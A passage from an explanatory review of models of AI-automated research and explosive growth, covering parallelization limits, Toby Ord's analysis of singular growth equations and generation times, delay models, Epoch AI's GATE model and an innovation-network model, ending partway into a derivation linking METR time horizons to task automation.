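The simple growth law allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. In AI research, some steps of a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide work and combine their results.

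Trammell therefore adds a second limit to research effort, which he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Effective effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to coordinate them. If coordination improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still occurs. If it improves more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

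The historical estimates of r can't show which case applies, because until now the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Copies of an AI system can share code and experimental records immediately, so coordination might improve a lot when research is automated. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period to find the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

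Training time is a related constraint. Forethought tested a variant in which developers use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, so that training speeds up along with research. The results barely changed, but the variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. A fixed minimum time for each research cycle would limit growth much more severely.

### Efficiency and the tasks AI can't do

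The Forethought estimates start from full automation. Before that point, Tadepalli's two conditions require the returns to efficiency and the returns to taking over new tasks to both be above 1. His central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli estimated how fast AI takes over new tasks by combining METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. In his baseline, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still required people. About 46% of horizon growth comes from software, and only that part counts when hardware is fixed. The resulting returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

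Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. His model leaves out computation for experiments, so it doesn't settle Whitfill and Wu's question.

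*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the feedback today, before full automation. It measures AI ability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. It calculates that progress could keep accelerating without more people or hardware if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That figure has been rising, but such reports may overstate the benefit, so the true figure could be lower.

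## Toby Ord's analysis of growth equations

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency becomes infinite about two months after progress reaches ten times its starting speed. This happens because they chose a power law, under which any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. In August 2026 Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, found that under other equations such growth often doesn't do so. He also found that whether it does depends more on how long each round of improvement takes than on how much it adds.

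### When growth reaches infinity

Suppose that A grows according to some general law, dA/dt = f(A). Growth eventually overtakes every exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A rises. Reaching infinity at a finite date requires more than that. A small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if f is always positive and this integral converges, which means that the steps take a finite total time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

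For a power law, dA/dt = kA^p, the integral is finite whenever p is above 1 and infinite otherwise, so power laws allow nothing between exponential and singular growth. Other laws do. Under

dA/dt = A log A

the time needed to reach a level A is log log A − log log A₀. This rises extremely slowly but has no limit, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which is doubly exponential growth. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

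This law could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it to a power law for much the same reason. Ord considers it a narrow possibility, since duplicated effort or harder problems could easily slow growth. A slightly stronger effect, such as f(A) = A(log A)^1.01, would produce singular growth.

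Rising growth rates do not necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, then A = e^(0.05t²), where A is the measure relative to its starting level, t is in months and the percentages are treated as continuous growth rates. A reaches about 1,300 after one year and 3 trillion after two, but it is finite at every date. By contrast, a power-law curve with growth rates of 10% at month one and 30% at month three would have a rate of 15% at month two and reach infinity at month four.

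### The time one round takes

All these equations assume that better AI immediately speeds up the research that improves it. In practice, developers must first find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time when growth is continuous. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each last one unit, A is 2 after the first round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still very fast growth, but no choice of f can make A infinite in finite time, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each round adds a finite amount.

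Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If round n takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ, then growth is singular exactly when

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Ord calls the requirement on Tₙ the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. A generation time that shrinks towards zero does not always meet it. Tₙ = 1/n fails because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Tₙ = 1/n^1.01, which shrinks slightly faster, meets the condition.

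He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, at time 2.1, it has more than 600 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. A has gained only about 500 by time 100, but it reaches infinity at time 100.6.

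The non-singular process is enormously larger for almost the whole period, so whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous or disruptive it would be. Doubling times are also a poor guide to whether growth is singular. If each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time can approach zero while the generation time stays the same, and growth still isn't singular.

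### A fixed delay in Chan and colleagues' model

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, added a delay to the model that Chan and colleagues used. Research labour depends on software as it was T months earlier, while the difficulty of further progress depends on software today:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × A(t − T)^λ

They proved that any fixed delay T, however short, prevents singular growth for every value of r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, log A eventually grows exponentially, doubling every T × ln 2/ln r. With Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.39 and a delay of three months, log A would double roughly every 6.4 months.

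The delay matters well before that long-run pattern sets in. Li and colleagues start from a growth rate that would double efficiency every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Without a delay, efficiency becomes infinite after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay, and efficiency constant before the start, a numerical solution gives only about a 13-fold gain after 18 months, compared with 16-fold for a steady exponential with the same initial rate. For the first three months, ideas get harder to find but the AI workforce doesn't improve, and the feedback takes more than a year to make up for this.

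That result assumes that every improvement is delayed. A more efficient way of running existing models could enlarge the AI workforce within days, while a new pretraining method might take months. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems that also have an immediate feedback channel. Slow training runs would not prevent a singularity if immediate improvements could sustain acceleration by themselves. Ord doubts that they could, because the fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. For example, an AI that keeps redesigning the software around an unchanged model would probably run out of improvements quickly.

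*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same limit on speed using a separate model of whether a small improvement in AI grows or fades over successive development cycles. Under the research law above, the improvement grows if r is above 1. More researchers or computation can make it grow faster, but its growth rate cannot exceed ln r/T. Once growth reaches that limit, only a shorter development cycle can speed it up.

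### Changing the measure of capability

The shape of a growth curve also depends on what A measures. Elo ratings, the usual scores for chess players and programs, are logarithms of a measure of playing strength. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the true one.

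The next table shows what happens to several growth laws when a researcher uses log A instead of A.

| dA/dt | Growth of A | Growth of log A | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | Linear | No |
| A log A | Doubly exponential | Exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | Faster than a hyperbola | Hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | Hyperbola | Slower than a hyperbola | Yes |

Whether growth is exponential or faster therefore depends on the measure, as do the doubling time and the growth exponent. For example, if A grows with an exponent of 1.4, then A² grows with an exponent of 1.2. Switching from A to log A or A² doesn't change whether growth reaches a singularity, or when, because all three become infinite at the same time.

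Even this conclusion fails if one measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of a certain kind of task, and this failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This curve is a hyperbola, yet reliability has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%. Ord compares such cases to coordinate singularities, which disappear when physicists describe the same object with different coordinates.

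Ord thinks METR's time horizons are somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. An infinite horizon could mean only that an AI system completes the kinds of task in METR's set with perfect reliability, whatever their length. Strictly, an infinite horizon at 50% success means only that the success rate never drops below half, but long tasks have so many steps that even this requires very few uncorrected mistakes. The system might still be bad at learning from experience or at original work, and another system might be able to do much harder tasks.

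On the superexponential curve in AI 2027's timelines model, horizons become infinite in December 2028. Such a curve may be a reasonable way to forecast when AI will do a programmer's job reliably, but it does not imply unlimited intelligence. It also does not imply infinitely fast AI research, because a horizon measures the length of a task, not how quickly AI completes it.

If A is software efficiency, an infinite A means an unlimited supply of AI labour, so Ord suggests that "labour explosion" describes these models better than "intelligence explosion". An unlimited supply of today's AI labour might still do badly at tasks whose answers nobody can reliably grade, since recent training methods depend on such grades. He also regards the models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient.

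### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

Ord lists several ceilings that might stop an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. Other ceilings are the available energy and materials, and the best performance possible with silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Progress might stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of some weakness in the AI systems that started the process, so two explosions could end at very different levels.

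A minimum generation time is a different kind of limit. If rounds cannot get shorter than some floor and each one improves AI by a constant percentage, growth settles into an exponential. Ord finds this quite plausible, and it leads to four phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and rounds get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
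4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the exponential turns out to have been the lower part of a logistic curve.

The length of each phase depends on how quickly rounds shorten and how far away the ceiling is. Suppose that each round doubles efficiency, that the first takes six months and that none can take less than one month. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, rounds reach the one-month minimum after 50 months and 17 doublings, or about 5 OOM. With a ceiling 6 OOM above the start, only about two doublings then remain before efficiency reaches half the ceiling, so the machine-speed exponential phase is very short. If each round is 30% shorter than the last, the superexponential phase lasts 17 months and five doublings. With the same ceiling, about fourteen doublings then remain before efficiency reaches half the ceiling, and most of them take one month each.

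A forecaster who sees only the superexponential phase might extend it to infinity in either case. That would put the singularity at month 60 with a 10% reduction per round, and at month 20 with a 30% reduction. In the example with the minimum generation time and no ceiling, efficiency would be about 27 doublings above the start at month 60 with the 10% reduction, and about eight at month 20 with the 30% reduction.

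Growth that never reaches a singularity could still be dangerously fast. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of AI progress would take one year. The initial jump in Forethought's model is a speed-up of this kind.

### Whether past returns can show what comes next

One of the paper's main conclusions is that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will be singular, unless they already know what kind of equation it follows. This is clearly right mathematically, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at arbitrarily high values of A, and measurements at lower values allow any continuation. Ord still counts rising returns as limited evidence of an explosion.

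How much the uncertainty matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers, and their number is initially growing at a rate that, if constant, would double it every 4.5 months. The table compares growth proportional to A log A with growth proportional to A^1.097. The second law reaches infinity in finite time, but the growth rate increases by the same amount under both laws while the number of researchers first grows tenfold.

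| Increase in AI researchers | Months under A log A | Months under A^1.097 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| 3 OOM | 33 | 33 |
| 6 OOM | 55 | 49 |
| 16 OOM | 96 | 65 |
| Infinite | Never | 67 |

Over the first tenfold increase, the curves differ too little to notice. If the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) away, at the bottom of Forethought's range, the choice of curve changes the date of reaching it by about six months out of four or five years. At 16 OOM, the top of the range, the difference is two and a half years. Whether growth reaches a singularity therefore matters much less for forecasts of the next few orders of magnitude than for claims about the end of the process.

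A larger risk is that the growth law changes after the measurements end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite, although the hyperbola would have risen twelvefold in the previous eleven months. Even a very long record of accelerating growth had therefore not been enough to establish that it would continue.

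Detecting acceleration is hard even when the form of the equation is known. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether progress is exponential or accelerating with an r of about 1.39. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. The table shows how many improvements the observer needs to see for a 5% error rate, and how much time then remains, on average, before efficiency becomes infinite.

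| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can detect acceleration much earlier from many small improvements than from a few large ones. Real observers would do worse, because they see occasional model releases and don't know the size of the effect they are looking for. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a reliable answer. The test also assumes a power law, so it treats acceleration and singular growth as the same thing. Under the wider set of equations Ord considers, an observer could correctly detect acceleration and still be wrong about the singularity.

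The date is especially uncertain if r is close to 1. Li and colleagues turned Ho and Whitfill's interval for r in image recognition, roughly 0.7 to 2.1, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median time to infinity without a delay is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 put the date arbitrarily far away. Burtsev similarly concludes that a feedback loop just past the threshold would at first look like ordinary acceleration, and that one cannot tell from the slope of a benchmark trend whether the threshold has been crossed.

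Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies can measure these directly, without choosing a growth curve. If the times stopped falling while progress continued, that would be evidence for a machine-speed exponential instead of a singularity. Faster feedback loops elsewhere in the research process could still change the result.

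## Two growth models with research feedback: GATE and the innovation-network model

The growth laws that Ord analyses describe AI systems that improve themselves with whatever resources they have. In an economy, someone also has to pay for research and chips, and revenue from better AI can fund more of both. Economists therefore often calculate software efficiency within their models instead of assuming a fixed trend. Efficiency depends on research effort, which depends on spending, which depends on output.

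GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, covers the whole chain from investment in AI to world output. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes others more productive. Both models can produce explosive growth. GATE's developers use the term for growth in world output of more than 30% a year, while Davidson and his co-authors use it for superexponential growth at any rate.

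### Research spending and the doubling time

A fixed doubling time implies that software will keep improving at the same pace whatever happens to research budgets. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, use the research law from the opening section instead, with money in place of labour:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency relative to the start of 2025, I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant. Spending starts at $5 billion a year, and S initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, doubling in about twelve months. By default, λ is 0.14 and β is 0.32.

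The value of λ is low because it measures the effect of money. Erdil and colleagues started from an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of labour, based on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35 because extra money buys little extra research labour. The returns to research, r, are therefore 1.25 for labour and 0.44 for money.

With these values, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by about 10%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it down by about 20%. Spending would have to rise almost fivefold with every doubling of efficiency to keep the doubling time at twelve months.

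The law also has a ceiling, K. The growth rate is multiplied by 1 − log S/log K, which slows growth gradually as S approaches K, as in the Gompertz curve described earlier. The GATE paper gives the default ceiling as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. The table uses 10,000 and shows the implied doubling time at each level of efficiency.

| Software efficiency | No ceiling, constant spending | Ceiling, constant spending | Ceiling, 100 times the spending |
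|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 1,000 | 9.0 years | 36 years | 19 years |

The software doubling time in GATE can be six months or several decades, depending on how much people spend and how much software has already improved.

### From investment to output in GATE

In GATE, an imaginary social planner who knows how the economy works makes all the decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides world output, initially $110 trillion, among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research on chips and research on software.

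In GATE, one dollar of chips initially performs 10^18 operations a year, and this figure at first grows by 27.5% a year. Under the default formula, adding as many chips in one year as the world already has costs ten times their normal price, and adding four times as many costs about 200 times their normal price. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Better chip designs improve only new chips, whereas better software immediately improves the whole stock, so software is the faster way to raise effective compute.

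The planner then splits effective compute between training and running AI systems. At the start, the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations and AI can do 10% of the tasks in the economy. AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches 10^36.5 operations, a figure Erdil and colleagues took from Biological Anchors. The share of tasks AI can do starts to rise about 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) below that level, and each further OOM adds about 15 percentage points.

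Computation used to run a model can partly replace training computation. By default, up to 5 orders of magnitude of extra running computation can replace 2.5 orders of magnitude of training computation. Full automation is therefore technically possible with a training run of 10^34 effective operations, although the hardest tasks would then take an extremely large amount of computation to run.

The rest of the effective compute runs "digital workers". One digital worker needs at least 10^15 effective operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. Better software efficiency therefore increases both the number of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each task. Digital and human workers use ordinary capital to produce output, and the planner reinvests part of that output.

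Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier work on AI takeoff at modelling this last step, in which revenue from automation pays for more chip factories.

### What GATE caps

Software and hardware efficiency both have ceilings, and GATE applies the same gradual limit to each. The software ceiling is largely a guess. Erdil and colleagues considered three arguments for it:

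- The smallest computation that could in principle train a good image classifier is about 10 OOM less than a leading system used.
- A human brain performs about 12 OOM fewer operations in its first thirty years than one estimate of what it would take to train human-level AI.
- Software has improved by about 4 OOM since 2014, and another 4 seems more likely than not.

Their default is close to the third and far below the other two. Users can set the ceiling as low as 50 or as high as 100 million, and the top of that range overlaps with the low end of Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOM.

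The hardware ceiling has a better physical basis, because it starts from an estimate of the most operations per unit of energy that ordinary silicon chips could ever perform. Assuming electricity at a tenth of today's price and chips that last ten years, the ceiling is 10^23 operations a year per dollar, 5 OOM above the starting level. This calculation uses a limit for very low-precision arithmetic, and the paper's figure for more precise arithmetic would lower the ceiling by about 1 OOM.

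A separate limit applies to the total amount of computation, because chips give off heat. If the world has enough chips for Q operations a year, the usable amount is

Q/(1 + Q/C)

where C is 2 × 10^38 operations a year. Erdil and colleagues calculated C by allowing computation to use 1% of the energy that the Earth receives from the sun. If Q grows exponentially, usable computation follows a logistic curve, so GATE contains both of the S-curves from the opening section. The heat limit is 10 OOM above the computation available for running AI in 2025, and software would normally come close to its own ceiling long before then.

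The last cap is on the share of tasks AI can do, which stops at 100%. GATE has no general technological progress outside AI, so once AI can do every task, output can grow only through more machines and better AI. The growth rate then levels off at a high level.

### How quickly growth becomes explosive

Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reported that growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reported that, with the model's default inputs, world output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50–70% of tasks.

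Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, had expected explosive growth, because chips and software can multiply far faster than people can. Growth theory gives a simple reason for this. If machines can fully replace workers, as Trammell and Korinek explain, output is

Y = AK + BL

where K is capital, L is human labour, B is how productive labour is, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even with a constant A, machines that build machines make output grow exponentially. If A rises, growth is superexponential. Automating production is enough for this, while automating research alone may not be.

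Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how early the acceleration came and how little it took. They had expected the tasks that AI could not yet do to hold growth back much more. The formula for combining tasks helps explain the result. If AI labour for the automated tasks is unlimited and human workers can move to the other tasks, automating 30% of tasks can raise the economy's total labour input about 2.5-fold, automating 50% almost sixfold, and automating 90% about 350-fold. Each of these is a one-time gain, but growth is very fast if the automated share rises from 10% to 50% within a few years.

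The default simulation has growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". They tried to moderate it with three additions:

- The planner sees only a tenth of the benefit of research, since companies can't capture all the benefits of what they discover.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

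With all three in place, output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation. Making tasks much harder to substitute for one another usually didn't prevent a large acceleration. Epoch AI also found that, even with low returns to software and hardware research, the world could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

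These tests are less demanding than they seem because they all assume that AI can do every task once it has enough effective compute. The second addition changes only what investors believe, and they learn the truth as automation proceeds. The tests therefore show that explosive growth is hard to avoid if full automation is possible with roughly the assumed amount of effective compute. They don't test whether that assumption is right, and Erdil and colleagues allow a range of 8 orders of magnitude for the amount required.

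### Twenty-five trillion dollars in the first year

GATE's least realistic prediction is that the planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion, spread over several years, that OpenAI's Stargate project had announced. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth an enormous amount.

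Reducing the visible benefit of research hardly changed investment. Adding investor uncertainty as well lowered it to about 15% of world output, still many times the actual amount. Potlogea and Ho suggested several other explanations for the gap, including fear of future taxes and regulation, uncertainty about the cost of robots, and ordinary caution. They could not say which mattered most, but they took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside its possible harms.

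A gap this large is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. GATE's planner knows the cost of full automation, except for any uncertainty the user adds, and considers the benefit to everyone, while investors don't know the cost or how much of the benefit they would keep. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Some critics think the model makes growth too easy because it leaves out the time businesses need to adopt new technology, the robots that physical work requires, and the market power of AI companies. It also leaves out training data. Potlogea and Ho reply that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that adding more until the results look sensible would amount to choosing the results in advance.

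Other critics think GATE is too conservative because AI in the model does not improve technology in general. Erdil and colleagues left this effect out partly because, with many plausible inputs, it would make growth reach infinity at a finite date, and a planner who maximises consumption over all future time can't compare plans that all give infinite consumption.

The same critics object that GATE doesn't allow an explosion driven by software alone. In the model, better AI helps software research only by raising output, which pays for more research. With λ at 0.14, extra spending speeds up software progress very little. Improving software by 1 OOM a year would initially require research spending of about $25 trillion a year, and improving it by 2 OOM a year would require more than thirty times world output. So Potlogea and Ho say that such rapid software progress could occur in GATE only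 if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

An AI company whose models write its code can use more AI researchers without waiting for world output to grow. GATE is therefore the wrong model for Forethought's question of what happens inside a company after it automates research.

### Other software curves in GATE

Epoch AI's test with low research returns changed software and hardware together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the software curve. A rough calculation from the default inputs can, but it isn't a run of the model and ignores the cost of building chips quickly.

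Full automation first becomes possible with a training run of 10^34 effective operations. Under GATE's law, ten years of constant research spending makes hardware about ten times as efficient, so a dollar of chips performs about 10^19 operations a year. The chips needed to complete the training run in one year then cost 10^15/S dollars. The table gives S and the cost after ten years for several software assumptions.

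| Software assumption | Gain in ten years | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1× | $1,000 trillion |
| GATE's law, constant spending | 24× | $42 trillion |
| GATE's law, 100 times the spending | 74× | $14 trillion |
| Fixed 16-month doubling time | 180× | $5.5 trillion |
| Fixed 12-month doubling time | 1,000× | $1 trillion |
| Fixed 4.6-month doubling time, stopping at 10,000 | 10,000× | $0.1 trillion |

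Replacing GATE's research law with a steady exponential at the same initial rate would make software about forty times better after ten years. Even Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month doubling time, one of the slowest estimates in the literature, gives more progress than GATE's law does with a hundred times today's spending. GATE's software curve is therefore pessimistic, if anything, and its growth results don't rely on optimistic assumptions about software.

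The ceiling has much less effect than the falling returns. With constant spending, removing the ceiling raises the ten-year gain from 24-fold to 39-fold, and lowering it to 50 reduces the gain to 13-fold. The ceiling matters more when spending is high. With a hundred times the spending, removing it raises the gain from 74-fold to 180-fold.

All the costs in the table except the first are below one year's world output, and a planner willing to spend $25 trillion a year on AI could pay them. Changing the software curve in GATE therefore changes the date and cost of full automation, but not whether it eventually arrives. If investors would never spend more than $1 trillion on chips for one training run, the curve would determine whether full automation came within ten years. A fixed twelve-month doubling time would be just fast enough, since it gives a thousandfold software gain in that time.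 Under GATE's law with constant spending, the same gain would take more than eighty years, so nearly all the remaining improvement would have to come from hardware.

### Feedback across a network of sectors

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, AI also improves technology outside AI, as GATE's critics wanted. Research in each sector has diminishing returns, but discoveries in one sector can also raise research productivity in others, and these links form the innovation network. For example, better chips let software researchers run more AI systems, and better software can help to design chips.

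Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector help another, whose advances then help the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Automation strengthens both loops by letting machines replace researchers and workers, whose numbers grow slowly. Growth becomes superexponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

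According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Without automation, diminishing returns to capital keep the return below a dollar, and growth stays steady.

A simplified economy shows how the loops add up. It is much cruder than the network in the paper, and the numbers below are not the paper's results. Suppose that AI does all software research and a share f of the work in chip research and in producing goods. A 1% increase in AI labour then adds f% to the total labour in those two sectors. The economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, so the amount of AI labour is

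AI labour ∝ software efficiency × operations per dollar × output

Now suppose that AI labour grows by 1% a year for a long time. Three things follow:

- Software efficiency grows by r_S% a year, where r_S is the returns to software research.
- Operations per dollar grow by f × r_H% a year, where r_H is the returns to chip research.
- Output grows by f% a year, once ordinary capital has caught up.

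Each of these gains supplies more AI labour. If together they supply more than the 1% that produced them, growth speeds up. The condition for explosive growth is therefore

r_S + f(r_H + 1) > 1

The terms r_S and f × r_H are the technological feedback, and the remaining f is the economic feedback. If AI does nothing outside software research, f is zero and the condition becomes r_S > 1, as in the models of the previous two sections.

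### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation produced a singularity within six years.

The singularity is the date at which the model's equations give infinite values, so the result is better interpreted as a prediction that growth would become extremely fast within six years, until something outside the model slowed it down. Ord's objection that such models ignore the time each round of improvement takes also applies here.

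In the simplified economy, even 5% automation matters because the returns to chip research are so high. GATE's default inputs imply an r_H of about 5.2 for labour. With f at 5%, the chip and output terms add 0.31 to the left side of the condition, so software research needs returns of only 0.69 instead of 1 to meet it.

The table converts this into doubling times for software efficiency by dividing 9.7 months, Tadepalli's doubling time for research labour, by r_S.

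| Automation outside software research | Lowest r_S for explosive growth | Slowest past doubling time that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 9.7 months |
| 5% | 0.69 | 14 months |
| 10% | 0.38 | 26 months |
| 16% | close to 0 | almost any |

Patel and Han's thirteen-month doubling time, otherwise too slow for explosive growth, is just fast enough with 5% automation. A sixteen-month doubling time would need about 6.4%. Small amounts of automation in the wider economy can therefore change whether a given estimate of past software progress implies explosive growth.

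These thresholds are sensitive to r_H, and estimates of r_H near 5 assume that the chip industry gained nothing from research done elsewhere. If r_H were 2, automating 5% of other work would lower the threshold for r_S only to 0.85. To meet it, software efficiency would need to have doubled about every eleven months or faster. The simplified economy also leaves out computation for experiments.

Bottlenecks are another concern, because the formula assumes that increases in AI labour add the same percentage to output however abundant that labour becomes. If human tasks are hard to replace, each further increase would add less while the automated share of work stays fixed at 5%. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough, a demanding condition that the headline 5% figure doesn't convey.

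### Other software curves in the network model

If software growth were slower but the returns to research were the same, the singularity would come later. In a system of power laws like the simplified economy, halving all the initial growth rates doubles the time to the singularity, so six years would become twelve. Halving only the software rate would cause a shorter delay, because the other sectors' initial growth rates would be unchanged. If the slower growth also means a lower r_S, there may be no singularity, as the table shows.

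A fixed exponential would change the result completely. If software efficiency doubled on a set schedule whatever anybody spent on research, r_S would drop out of the condition, leaving

f(r_H + 1) > 1

With r_H at 5.2, explosive growth requires about 16% automation outside software research. At 5%, growth would no longer explode, and AI labour would settle into exponential growth about 1.45 times as fast as software's. The software doubling time would then determine how fast the economy grew, but not whether growth exploded. In the simplified economy, a sixteen-month doubling time would eventually add about 4 percentage points to annual output growth, and a 4.6-month doubling time would add about 13. Both figures are probably too high because they ignore bottlenecks.

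A ceiling on software also leads to the same threshold. Growth could accelerate for a while, but as software approached its limit, further research would achieve less and less, and r_S would in effect fall to zero. Whether growth kept accelerating would then depend on chip research and on how much of the economy AI had automated by that time. Growth would slow down with 5% automation but could keep accelerating with more than about 16%.

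Chips have a ceiling too, and once they reached it, r_H would also fall to zero. The condition would then become f > 1, which is impossible because AI can't do more than all of the work. Once both ceilings were reached, full automation would give at most exponential growth from machines that build more machines, as it does in GATE. Superexponential growth could then continue only if research elsewhere in the network kept raising productivity.

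## From AI capability to economic output: bottleneck models and scenarios

The network model gives explosive growth only if AI takes over human tasks fast enough to keep the bottlenecks from those tasks from holding back output. Economists who expect bottlenecks to last get much smaller economic effects from the same progress in AI. In their models, output can level off even while AI capability grows exponentially.

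### From time horizons to automated tasks

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated how long AI would take to go from doing half the tasks in an industry to doing nearly all of them. He started from METR's time-horizon trend and assumed, for simplicity, that horizons double every six months.

On METR's S-curve of success rates, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) for a task that takes a person a time T are

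odds = (h/T)^b

where h is the time horizon and b is the steepness of the S-curve. If h doubles every D months, the odds double every D/b months. A probability whose odds grow exponentially follows a logistic curve, so the share of tasks of this length that AI can do is

share = 1/(1 + 2^(−bt/D))

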